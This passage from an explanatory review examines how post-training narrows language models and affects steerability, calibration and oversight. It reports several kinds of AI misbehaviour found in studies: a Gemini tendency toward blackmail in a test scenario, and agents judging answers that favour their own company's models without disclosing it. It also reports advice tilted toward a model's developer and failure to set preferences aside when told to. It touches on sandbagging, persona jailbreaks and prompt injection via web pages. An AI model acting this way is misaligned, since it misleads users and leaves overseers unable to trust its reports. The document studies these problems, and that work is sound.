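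The proof makes the simplifying assumptions that the datasets are independent, that their content follows a particular long-tailed distribution, and that a larger model captures longer sequences perfectly. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the theory's main limitation. A bigger problem may be that the proof treats the model as having compressed all three datasets together, each weighted by its size. Developers train on them one after another, and recent examples can have an influence far out of proportion to their number. The theory gives a plausible reason for tuning to be fragile, but the factor of 1,000 isn't a realistic forecast.

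### Reversal and correction

Suppose a developer's travel assistant recommends Lisbon to everyone. Training it to write like a forum post again would undo its tuning, since the base model could already write that way. Training it to weigh each traveler's past ratings would be a correction, and both the base model and the tuned one may be poor at that. Evidence that a few hundred examples can undo safety training doesn't show that a few hundred could teach this skill. If the elasticity theory is right, the correction would also be easy to undo, because it would come from a small dataset.

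Some encouraging results on retraining are closer to recovering what a model had lost than to correcting it. Recognition training restored Llama's ability to follow opposing instructions, which it had before its one-sided training, and broader SFT examples restored some of the variety that Olmo 3's base model had.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tried to change the positions models take on contested topics, which is closer to giving them a new goal. They first ran SFT on Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models, using either Alpaca or WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions about values and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

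SFT set the models' positions early. Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smallest Llama's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points, nearly all in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca barely changed the share of neutral answers but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. The models were picking up the tone of the data, as about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

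Further training on standard preference data usually changed these positions much less. DPO moved no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change by more than 13 points. But SimPO, a variant of DPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points, so Bhatia and colleagues go too far in calling the effect minimal for all three methods they tried. They found that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets mostly differ in style and take similar positions, so the data provided little signal about values.

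They then wrote 9,453 preference pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the preferred responses supported immigration, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 53 points, SimPO by 15 and the reinforcement learning method PPO by 0. The researchers attribute PPO's result to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. When the preferred responses opposed immigration, DPO moved the model toward opposition, but opposition didn't become its main position.

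This difference could simply come from the starting odds, since an answer that starts out rare can stay in the minority even after it becomes much more likely. More generally, a model's existing preferences can affect how it responds to retraining.

### Why deleting bad examples often fails

If SFT sets many of a model's habits, developers might hope to remove a bad habit by finding the SFT examples that cause it and retraining without them. This would matter for commercial models too. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), researchers ran only SFT on the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests that included refusals, moral dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks, these models scored much like the released versions. The team doesn't claim this holds for other model families.

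The same team found that deletion works surprisingly badly. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) looks at three unwanted traits of Gemini, including *date confusion*, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data. Date confusion appeared when another Gemini model had written the answers, but largely disappeared when other companies' models had written them.

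They then singled out the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date.

| Answers to the date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's original data | Appears |
| Olmo's original data | Gemini's | Disappears |
| None, prompts deleted | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

Replacing the answers removed the trait, but deleting them didn't. Without any examples of how to handle dates, the model seems to have inferred how from Gemini's style elsewhere in the data. The same pattern held for a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, using 540 role-play prompts instead of the date prompts. The third trait, expressing distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, depended less on which model wrote the answers.

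These experiments complicate the claim that a model's values come from SFT. A trait that appears at SFT can come from the model that wrote the training answers, as may have happened with Olmo 3's loss of variety.

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found similar failures in Olmo 3. They ran a small version of its SFT on about 25,000 examples, scored each example by how much it likely contributed to a behavior, and retrained without the highest-scoring 10% or 25%. The scores came from an AI judge or from methods based on the model's activations and gradients. For most of the seven behaviors, removing these examples did no better than removing examples at random.

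One of the behaviors was telling upset users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained such wording, yet removing the 10% of examples judged most responsible for the behavior didn't reduce it. Removing all bold text from the training data didn't make the model use bold less often, either. Some of the behaviors, including a liberal lean, appeared after training on coding problems alone.

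The scoring methods themselves can work. When Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, the AI judge found almost all the risky examples, and removing them cut the rate of misaligned answers from 19% to zero. They suspect that in Olmo, the other behaviors already belonged to an assistant character the model had learned before SFT, so any chat-like training could bring them out. That fits the evidence from the Assistant Axis. However, their SFT was much weaker than the released model's. Only 49% of their model's answers passed their test for a usable assistant response, compared with 98% for the released SFT model.

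### Tracing a behavior to preference pairs

Deleting or changing training data has worked better for some behaviors that come from preference tuning. *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to tune Olmo 3. Before training, researchers ran the pairs through a model and identified which of its internal concepts distinguished the preferred responses from the rejected ones. These concepts predicted what DPO would strengthen or weaken, accounting for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned (R² of 0.9).

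DPO on this data improved general performance but made models more likely to answer harmful requests, especially those presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred response went along with a dangerous story and the rejected one refused. Correcting for these pairs gave a similar performance gain without the loss of safety. The method also revealed problems nobody had thought to test for, such as models newly responding with enthusiasm to fan fiction in which a character's flatulence kills the fish in a pond.

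Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, attributes this to publishing every preference pair, the intermediate models and the training recipes. Outside researchers could not repeat the work on most commercial models.

Goodfire sells a tool based on the method, but it also reports where the fixes fell short. Models invented more web links after DPO, and the fixes only partly reduced this. The fixes also did not eliminate the models' praise for users who wrote profound-sounding nonsense about physics.

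Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports an earlier experiment on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 in which swapping the preferred and rejected labels on flagged pairs worked better than removing the pairs. Swapping the labels cut compliance with certain harmful requests by 78%, while removing the pairs cut it by 63%.

How easily a habit can be fixed may depend more on the kind of behavior than on whether it came from preference tuning or SFT. Preference pairs do show what the model is being taught more explicitly than single examples do. But Goodfire's clearest successes on real data involved refusing harmful requests, and refusal was also the one behavior that Rosser and Lee could reliably reduce by filtering SFT data. A refusal is easy to recognize in a single example, while a habit like praising bad physics may depend on many examples that each look harmless.

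## Training methods that preserve or restore steerability

Tuning does not always make models harder to steer, because changes to the training method can help. Some narrow repairs have worked: recognition training restored Llama's ability to take either side of a disagreement, calibration-aware fine-tuning reduced overconfidence on exam questions, and a marker in the prompt helped models use supplied text. Other methods aim more broadly to keep many answers or perspectives available.

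Going back to the base model sacrifices too much answer quality. *Beyond Surface Alignment* tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B on real chatbot requests. The base model gave about three times as many distinct kinds of answer, but a separate scoring model rated the tuned version's answers far higher.

### How Spectrum Tuning works

Sorensen and colleagues built *Spectrum Tuning* to teach the skills that their tests found tuned models losing. It is a form of SFT, but the data isn't chat. The procedure has four steps:

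1. Pick a task, such as one traveler's ratings of past trips. Write a short description, then list the examples in random order. Each example has an output (the rating) and usually an input (the trip).
2. Leave out the description 20% of the time, so the model also learns to work from examples alone.
3. Train the model to predict the outputs, with no loss on the description or the inputs. If there is no description, skip the first output too, since the model has little to base a prediction on.
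4. Go through the data only once.

Training on the first output rewards *coverage* and *matching*. The model has seen only the description, so any valid answer could come next. As in base training, log loss is lowest when the model covers all the valid answers and gives each a probability equal to its real frequency.

Training on the later outputs teaches the model to update its predictions based on the earlier ones. For example, after three low ratings for beach resorts, a model that lowers its prediction for the next one will usually have a lower loss. Shuffling the examples teaches the model that their order doesn't matter. The model sees the data only once because on a second pass it could start to memorize each traveler's answers, which would make it overconfident about new travelers.

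Removing parts of the method reduced the number of distinct valid answers. Counting only the first output lowered it from 42 to 33 when the model was given three examples, and counting only the last output lowered it from 37 to 17 when the model was given only a description.

### What it restores

The researchers trained the base versions of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on about 38,800 sequences, then tested them on tasks from other data sources. They also trained the already tuned versions the same way. The table shows averages across the three model families. Loss and accuracy are relative to Spectrum Tuning from the base model, and the last two rows count distinct valid answers in 100 samples.

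| Measure | Base | Tuned | Spectrum Tuning from base | Spectrum Tuning from tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice loss | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Free-text loss | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Divergence from target distributions | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 |
| Valid answers, description and examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 | 45.2 |

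The last column gives the best evidence on whether the loss is permanent. With a fairly small amount of further training, Spectrum Tuning reversed most of the loss in models that had already been through ordinary post-training, and on some measures it made them better than the base model.

Most of the improvement on multiple-choice tasks is in confidence, though. Accuracy was nearly the same in all four columns. Ordinary tuning had barely reduced accuracy on these five tasks, so the results can't show whether Spectrum Tuning would repair the accuracy losses found across the wider suite.

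A lower loss doesn't always mean better steering. On the flight task, Spectrum Tuning cut Llama's loss from 1.45 to 1.12, but accuracy fell from 42% to 33%. Both results are about what the model would get by giving every option equal probability, so it had learned to express uncertainty about what the traveler wanted, which is better than being confidently wrong but isn't steering. Llama did learn more from the examples on the task of judging whether a number belongs to a set, where its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 69.1%.

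With 3,900 sequences, training on single-answer benchmarks gave the same multiple-choice loss as training on the steering data in Spectrum Suite. The steering data was better for matching distributions (a divergence of 0.086, against 0.111 for the benchmarks) and for producing valid answers from a description (22 against 13).

### The cost in chat and precise instructions

Spectrum-tuned models aren't good assistants. On standard tests of general ability, they score about as well as base models and generally worse than ordinary tuned models. They gave chat responses only when the prompt described a helpful assistant, and one version of the prompt also included four sample exchanges.

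In human ratings of Gemma's chat responses, the Spectrum-tuned model gave more distinct valid responses than either the base model or the ordinary tuned model on 100 very open-ended requests. On a second set of requests, it did no better than the base model. Many of those requests had exact requirements, such as an answer in five words, which the Spectrum-tuned model often failed to meet.

The test that started from tuned models measured steering, matching and coverage but not chat quality, so it doesn't show whether one model can have both sets of skills. Sorensen and colleagues think the two might conflict so fundamentally that developers would need a separate model for each.

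### Choosing how often each perspective appears

Spectrum Tuning replaces the usual training. *Stance-distribution matching*, which Dierking and colleagues propose in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, keeps RLHF. On questions where people reasonably disagree, it adds a second penalty for moving away from the developer's chosen mix of perspectives. Training then maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL penalty − (1/η) × Σ p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)]

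where p(s) is the share of the model's answers that express perspective s, and q(s) is the target share. A smaller η makes the new penalty stronger.

The researchers prove two things about the ideal solution, assuming that each answer expresses one perspective and that the model can give any answer any probability. The first is that the penalty changes only how often each perspective appears. Within a perspective, every answer keeps the same relative probability as under ordinary RLHF. The second is that the new shares are a *geometric interpolation* between the RLHF shares and the target:

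p(s) is proportional to p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α, where α = β/(β + η)

The travel model starts out evenly split between fixed and open itineraries, and the reward is 0.1 higher for fixed ones. With β = 50, ordinary RLHF makes the odds 148 to 1 in favor of fixed itineraries. If the developer wants an even split (odds of 1 to 1), the new odds are 148 raised to the power 1 − α.

| η | α | Fixed itinerary |
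|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 99.3% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 52% |

With α at one half, the geometric average of the two shares is still 92%, while an ordinary average would be about 75%. The penalty has to be fairly strong before the minority view becomes common, but the result is then stable as β rises. If β rises to 500, ordinary RLHF recommends the fixed itinerary almost 100% of the time, while the model with η = 5 goes from recommending it 61% of the time to only 62%.

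With η = 5, open itineraries make up 39% of the answers. If two thirds of the open itineraries under ordinary RLHF were for Lisbon and one third for Kraków, these would now make up 26% and 13% of all answers. One limit of the method is that the new penalty does not reward variety within a perspective. If RLHF had already reduced the open itineraries to a single stock answer, the model would now give that answer more often.

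### How the judges estimate stance

Dierking and colleagues estimate p(s) with an AI judge because no one can compute it exactly. GPT-5.6-Luna first checks whether a question touches on the chosen disagreement. If it does, the language model writes eight answers, and GPT-5.6-Luna rates each answer's stance from 1 to 7 or flags the answer as malformed. A running count of roughly the last 256 ratings gives each stance's current share. Each answer then earns a bonus equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its stance's target share to its current share. If 25% of answers should have a stance of 6 and only 5% do, an answer with that stance earns log 5, or about 1.6.

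The theorems don't cover this version, which pools the count across all relevant questions. A model could therefore recommend a fixed plan for every holiday and an open one for every workday and still meet a target of an even split.

The test was small, with only two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each run, a reward model favored one side of one disagreement, while the new penalty pushed the model's stances on another toward a target. In the first run, the reward model favored competition and success, and answers taking that side rose from 43% to 97%. Meanwhile, the KL divergence between the model's stances on deference to leaders and their target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the divergence for individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mostly because the model gave fewer neutral answers.

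Both runs included the penalty, so they don't show how those stances would have changed without it. More importantly, the experiment measured default behavior, not steerability. A model that argues for each side half the time could still ignore a request to argue for one of them, and the paper explicitly offers no guarantee against this. The researchers suggest combining the method with recognition training.

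### Rewarding samples that match a distribution

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to follow a distribution given in the prompt, which is closer to steering. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, but the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. It could state the distribution correctly, just as large tuned models can estimate public opinion better than they can simulate it.

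Their reward for each sample is twice the difference between the outcome's target probability and its share among the other samples in the group. If heads should come up 30% of the time but makes up 60% of the other samples, another heads earns −0.6 and another tails earns 0.6. An outcome's reward falls as it becomes more common, so no single outcome stays the best one to produce.

After one to three GPU-hours of training, the probability of heads fell to 4.1%, a large improvement but still eight times the target. The model also got better at kinds of distribution it hadn't trained on, including survey opinions, and largely kept its general abilities. This is good evidence against blaming reinforcement learning itself. The reward used here encourages the model to keep using a second good answer, which the usual reward doesn't do.

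### Preference training that favors rare good answers

Developers may be able to reduce the narrowing from preference tuning just by changing which responses they compare. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample many responses to a prompt and score them. Their method, DivPO, uses the most unusual of the high-scoring responses as the preferred response and the most common of the low-scoring ones as the rejected one, whereas ordinary DPO would often use the best and the worst. The rest of the training is standard DPO.

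When asked to invent people, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct named more than 10% of them Astrid. DivPO made the names, birthplaces and jobs up to 45.6% more diverse than DPO did. The training and the test used the same prompt, so this result alone doesn't show that the model would give more varied answers to other prompts. In stories, diversity rose by 74.6% with similar win rates. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists related methods that give more weight to unusual responses or reward surprise directly.

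A newer method, MoDA, lets the user choose when to get varied responses. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to answer each request in six numbered roles, using prompts as simple as "You are role 3". A response earned a bonus for differing from the most similar of the other five, but only if it was good enough compared with the original model's responses. Without a role number, the model is meant to answer as usual.

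The trained model gave 40 different shades when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, up from 18. Its semantic diversity was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best DivPO model, and its average score on seven general benchmarks was 7 points higher. So in this experiment, greater variety didn't reduce ability. However, the role numbers have no fixed meaning, so a user who wants the view of someone who dislikes beaches can't know which role to ask for.

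### Keeping the base model's range of topics

SFT causes much of the narrowing in stories. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested why by fine-tuning models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary SFT, models trained on fewer topics also wrote about fewer topics. This supports Karouzos and colleagues' suspicion that narrow examples reduced Olmo 3's variety, although the experiment varied the number of topics, not the number of models that wrote the examples.

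One remedy separates what a response is about from how the model writes it. During base training, tags such as a location or topic come before each passage, so the model learns to predict tags as varied as the text on the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on the responses but not on the tags. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes its own tags, perhaps setting the story in Baghdad, and then follows them.

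At 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the ordinary SFT model and the base model. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for ordinary SFT. The main drawback is that the method needs tags throughout base training. When the team added them only at SFT, variety stayed close to that of ordinary SFT.

Developers who have both the base and tuned versions of a model could try a much simpler repair. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaces some of the tuned model's layers with the base model's. On questions with many correct answers, this made the answers more varied in three model families, and most remained correct.

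### Asking for several answers at once

Users can get more variety without any training, with the prompting method in *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). For example, they can ask a model for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke five times.

The researchers trace the problem partly to raters who prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness, the response that a base model found more predictable tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. Some of those responses may simply have been clearer, since the pairs were matched only on correctness. But if raters do favor typical text for its own sake, the reward is higher for the more typical of two equally good answers. In the researchers' model of RLHF, this raises each starting probability to a power above 1. With a power of 3, if Lisbon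 starts out 3 times as likely as Kraków, it ends up 27 times as likely.

On a poem task with the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the base model's semantic diversity was 45.4%. With a direct request, diversity fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, but with verbalized sampling it stayed around 30% at every stage. The tuned model could still write varied poems, so much of the diversity lost in DPO was lost only from its default responses.

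Asking for probabilities may not be what makes this work. Human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list of five, and 3.01 with probabilities added. The difference was larger for poems and stories. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers to simple questions when asked plainly for up to 100 answers, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. Adding probabilities helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model slightly.

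Quality can drop because the model has to write several responses at once. Zhang and colleagues saw a drop with the basic version of their prompt, though it was smaller in larger models. Asking the model to reason first prevented the drop.

Prompting also doesn't recover everything lost in tuning. When Springer and colleagues asked tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters for several stories at once, variety rose but stayed below the base models'. Prompting did even worse at matching exact frequencies, where the best training-free method Arabi and colleagues tried removed only 19% of the error.

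### One model with both sets of skills

The methods repair different things, and only Spectrum Tuning has direct evidence on learning a person's views from examples.

| Method | What improved | Main cost or gap | Largest model given the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Tuning | Confidence when learning from examples, matching, coverage | Weak chat and precise instruction following | 14 billion parameters |
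| Stance-distribution matching | Balance of default views | Needs a target and AI judges; steering untested | 8 billion |
| Rewards for matching a distribution | Sampling at stated frequencies | Needs a known target during training | 1.5 billion |
| DivPO and MoDA | Variety of good answers | Needs measures of quality and variety; no control over viewpoint | 8 billion |
| Tags from base training onward | Variety of topics | Has to start in base training | 2.5 billion |
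| Asking for several answers | Variety of answers | Longer outputs, sometimes lower quality | Commercial models, including GPT-4.1 |

These results suggest that tuning does not have to narrow a model. When the data or the reward encourages keeping several answers available, supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning can each preserve or restore part of what models lose under current recipes. However, none of the experiments produced a strong general assistant that also learned from a person's examples as well as its base model does.

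The other gap is that the training experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, although Zhang and colleagues tested their prompts on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The training results may not carry over to larger models, since Springer and colleagues found that larger models lose more variety in post-training, even though larger base models start with more.

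## What the loss means for oversight and correction

Every repair takes extra training, data or prompting, so developers have little reason to use one unless they can see how the loss harms them. An *alignment tax* is the ability or money that developers give up to make a model behave as intended. A high tax is itself a safety problem, because developers who skip the work gain an advantage.

InstructGPT's developers could reduce its alignment tax because standard tests revealed it. Those tests would miss a loss of steerability. Sorensen and colleagues compared base and tuned models and found that tuning did little harm on standard capability benchmarks but lowered accuracy on many Spectrum Suite tasks, a loss they call "often-overlooked". A developer who always chose the tuning recipe with the best benchmark scores could make each model harder to steer than the last without noticing.

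Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make a similar argument about calibration, which recent release reports leave out. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as seriously as missing training settings. Most benchmarks already supply the data needed to measure calibration. Measuring steerability would take more work, because testers have to decide which perspectives to request and what counts as adopting one.

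The loss may be small even if it is hidden. It would matter to people who oversee a model if it made the model harder to correct by instruction, if the model's misplaced confidence kept mistakes from reaching a reviewer, or if its narrow range of outputs hid faults during testing.

### Correcting a model by instruction

Developers keep changing their minds about how a model should behave. OpenAI publishes its current view in the Model Spec, which it reorganized on October 29, 2026, around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI made this change because models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human oversight.

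OpenAI's Model Spec gives each piece of guidance a level of authority, which determines who can override it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the main kinds of guidance.

| Guidance | Example | Who can override it | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No help with making a bomb | No user or developer | Resist instructions to the contrary |
| User-level default | Objectivity | Users and developers, by explicit instruction | Switch when told to |
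| Guideline | Tone | Users and developers, explicitly or through context | Work out what the person prefers |

The persona experiments showed that tuned models are often good at switching when told to. Guidelines depend more on inferring preferences from context, which is closer to the ability Sorensen and colleagues found weakened. The October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec relies on this ability more than earlier versions did. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision drops most of the detailed style guidance in favor of adapting to what people prefer, and adds a subsection on using past conversations and memories to understand them.

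A weak ability to infer preferences could even help objectivity, though. Users can ask the model to argue for one side, but it isn't supposed to pick a side because it guesses they want to hear it.

The revision also changed what some rules allow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that guidance on controlling side effects moved from the hard rules to the user-level defaults. Suppose a user tells a coding agent that it may delete anything in a test folder without asking. If training under the old rule had made the agent cautious whatever users said, it would now have to act on a principle that its training opposed. (This particular change may make little practical difference, since users could already permit a lot.)

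The CDEval experiment shows that such a failure is possible, because one-sided training left Llama almost unable to follow the opposing principle on multiple-choice questions. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* connects this to model specifications in a footnote, explaining that to follow a specification, a perfectly steerable model would only need to identify which rule applies. Most real situations are harder than the experiment, because nobody tells the model which principle is relevant or how to weigh it against others.

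OpenAI's approach differs greatly from that experiment, however. OpenAI doesn't train on a single value, and it wrote the Spec mainly for people to read. It makes many changes by retraining its models, so their response to retraining may matter more to OpenAI than their response to prompts. The loss would matter more to companies that build products on a finished model and set its policies in a prompt. It would also matter until training catches up with the Spec, which OpenAI usually writes up to three months ahead of its models' behavior.

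OpenAI's own tests are some evidence that the problem isn't growing. Newer models complied with the Spec better than older ones. OpenAI attributes this mostly to real improvement and slightly to judging old models by newer policies. But the newer models have had more training on these rules, and the tests don't measure how well a model follows a rule that its training opposed.

### Telling a model to set its preferences aside

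Some current models fail to follow an instruction to ignore their own preferences. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models that a group of friends couldn't agree on a weekend activity and wanted one of two options chosen at random. The prompt ended, "Don't factor in any preferences, just random." In separate conversations, the models had rated 100 activities by how much they liked them.

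GPT-5.5's ratings of the activities had a correlation of 0.82 with how often it picked each one, while an unbiased model would score about 0. Giving it a clock that showed millionths of a second lowered the correlation only to 0.53. GPT-5.5 often looked at the time first and then decided which digits would mean which activity. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias when they reasoned at maximum length.

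Default collapse could explain part of this. A model that can't spread its probability evenly will keep choosing an option it favors only slightly. The results with the clock are harder to explain that way, because the clock gave the model a source of randomness.

A second experiment more closely resembles oversight. Betley and colleagues asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to choose the best of four answers to each question in a file. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to four different models. Both agents favored answers attributed to more capable models. On a set of everyday requests, each also tended to favor answers attributed to its own company's models.

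The researchers then told the agents to load only the columns "appropriate for a fair, objective assessment of answer quality". This removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling the agents exactly which two columns to load removed it in both. So Codex could be corrected, but only by someone who already knew where the bias came from. Its messages would not have helped, since the researchers checked 500 runs of each agent and found no mention of a possible bias.

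Developers increasingly use models to monitor other models, and a monitor that favors its own company's models would be less useful. Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases are small and that they didn't test high-stakes tasks. They also didn't compare base and tuned models, so their results don't show that post-training made these preferences harder to override.

### Preferences that affect advice but not test scores

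In an August 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, Slama, Souly and colleagues examined what models do when nobody mentions the models' preferences. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* tested five frontier models on donation advice, refusals and task performance.

In a February version by Slama and colleagues, each model chose which recipient it preferred in all 2,556 possible pairs of 72 recipients. In separate conversations, it advised a simulated user on which of two recipients to support. The rankings from the two tasks closely matched, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When models divided a hypothetical $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. All five models also refused more often to give advice involving recipients they ranked lower.

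The models' preferences had little effect on task performance. The researchers gave the models reading questions and said that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did better when they preferred the recipient, but by less than one percentage point. One did slightly worse, and two showed no clear effect. Preferences made no detectable difference on complex tasks the models carried out as agents.

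This is reassuring about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. It also shows why preferences can go undetected. Standard benchmarks cover reading questions because those have right answers, but advice about charities has no right answer to check against.

Betley and colleagues give an example of how advice can be biased without containing anything false. A user with an interesting job had an offer of a duller one and asked only for research on how much interesting work matters. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape their own jobs, which makes a dull offer look better. Claude Fable 5 cited that paper in 50% of responses when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user already worked there.

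The charity results probably overstate how much models act on their preferences in ordinary use. The prompt acknowledged that the choice between two recipients was subjective, which Slama and colleagues think may have given models permission to use their own preferences. The study also included no base models, so it can't show whether tuning created the preferences or made them harder to change.

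Tilted advice also doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants donated an average of £25.80 after talking to an AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. But the experiment measured how much people gave to a charity, while Slama and colleagues looked at advice on which recipient to choose. Advice could easily affect the choice of recipient more than the amount given.

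### Knowing when to ask a person

An agent that acts for someone has to decide when to stop and ask. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe systems in which one model plans, another finds information and a third acts. Confidence can determine whether such a system continues, asks the user or stops, and an overconfident mistake early on affects every later step. Under the October Spec, models should also ask for clarification when they need it.

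Suppose a wrong booking causes a traveler ten times as much trouble as answering a question. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. If it is 97% confident in each of 100 bookings but right on only 70, it will make them all without asking. The 30 mistakes cause as much trouble as answering 300 questions, while asking about every booking would have taken only 100 questions.

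Overconfidence does less harm when people review a fixed share of an agent's work. If they have time to check 20 bookings in 100, they can start with the ones that have the lowest confidence scores. Inflated scores make no difference to this review as long as mistakes still tend to score lowest. Overconfidence is most dangerous where nobody has measured it, because a developer who has measured it can correct it fairly easily, at least on familiar tasks.

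Another gap in this argument is that most of the evidence on calibration comes from the probabilities models assign to answers on multiple-choice tests, but an agent asks for help by writing a question. It may ask at the right moments even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated, because developers can train models directly on when to ask. It would be more useful to compare how often an agent asks when it should, and how often it interrupts for no reason, before and after preference tuning.

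### Finding faults by sampling

Developers can test an assistant on far more conversations if another model plays the user, but a model with narrow outputs is a poor substitute for real people. If a thousand simulated travelers all state their preferences politely in the first message, the test never covers someone who changes their mind halfway through. Large tuned models can estimate opinion in percentages, as on SimBench, but that doesn't help here because the test needs realistic messages.

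Developers can avoid much of this problem by using a different model for the simulated users. A base model could write the messages, or a base and a tuned model could work together, as Kang and colleagues proposed. Outside testers have fewer options, since most companies don't release their base models.

Sampling can also reveal rare faults in the assistant itself. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of responses, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent samples is

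1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 100 samples, a tester has a 63% chance of seeing a fault that occurs 1% of the time. If tuning reduces the fault's rate to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%. Users will also meet the fault a tenth as often, so the model is no less safe, but they will still meet it. Even a fault that occurs once in 100,000 responses would appear about ten times in a million responses. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that standard calibration measures won't detect actions this rare.

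The tester has a bigger problem if tuning makes a fault rare under test prompts but not under the prompts real users write. Repeating the same test prompt thousands of times could then give false reassurance. This is plausible, since Lu and colleagues found that how far models drift from their assistant character depends on the conversation. Testing a wider variety of prompts would help more than sampling the same prompt more times.

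Narrowing may hide faults, but this is still a guess. Neither Sorensen and colleagues nor Karouzos and colleagues measured how many samples it takes to find a dangerous response before and after tuning.

### The case for resistance

A model that anyone could steer in any direction would be harder to oversee. Developers tune models to behave predictably, which lets a tester's findings apply to the next user. OpenAI describes truthfulness and objectivity as "anchors for trust and predictability" that shouldn't drift during a conversation. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* treats narrowing as the intended effect of tuning, because it makes desirable behavior reliable and undesirable behavior rare.

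Training should make a model harder to steer into helping with some requests, such as building a bomb, however the user words them. A model that resisted persona jailbreaks would be a better model, even though it would score worse on a test of whether it can adopt any perspective.

Base models are also a poor alternative for anyone who wants control. A company can't rely on one to obey a policy such as "never give out a customer's address", because it may continue the policy's text instead of following it. Post-training has almost certainly done far more good than harm for correction by instruction. Overseers would gain more from comparing tuning recipes with each other than from comparing tuned models with base models.

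These are good reasons for hard rules and stable defaults, but they don't justify a model that can't change a default when someone with the authority to do so asks.

### Separating authorized from unauthorized steering

Ideally, a model would change its behavior for people with the authority to change it and resist everyone else. The mathematics of RLHF allows this because the optimal solution treats each prompt separately, so a model can respond differently to the same request depending on who makes it. Recognition training also showed that a firm default and high steerability can coexist in one model.

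Teaching a model who has authority is harder, because it receives only text and the markers that label its source. The instruction "Ignore the refund policy" should change the model's behavior if it comes from the company running the service, but not if it appears on a web page the model is reading. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists malicious instructions hidden in a website among the ways a model might come to pursue the wrong objective, and the October 2026 version makes manipulation by third parties a separate category.

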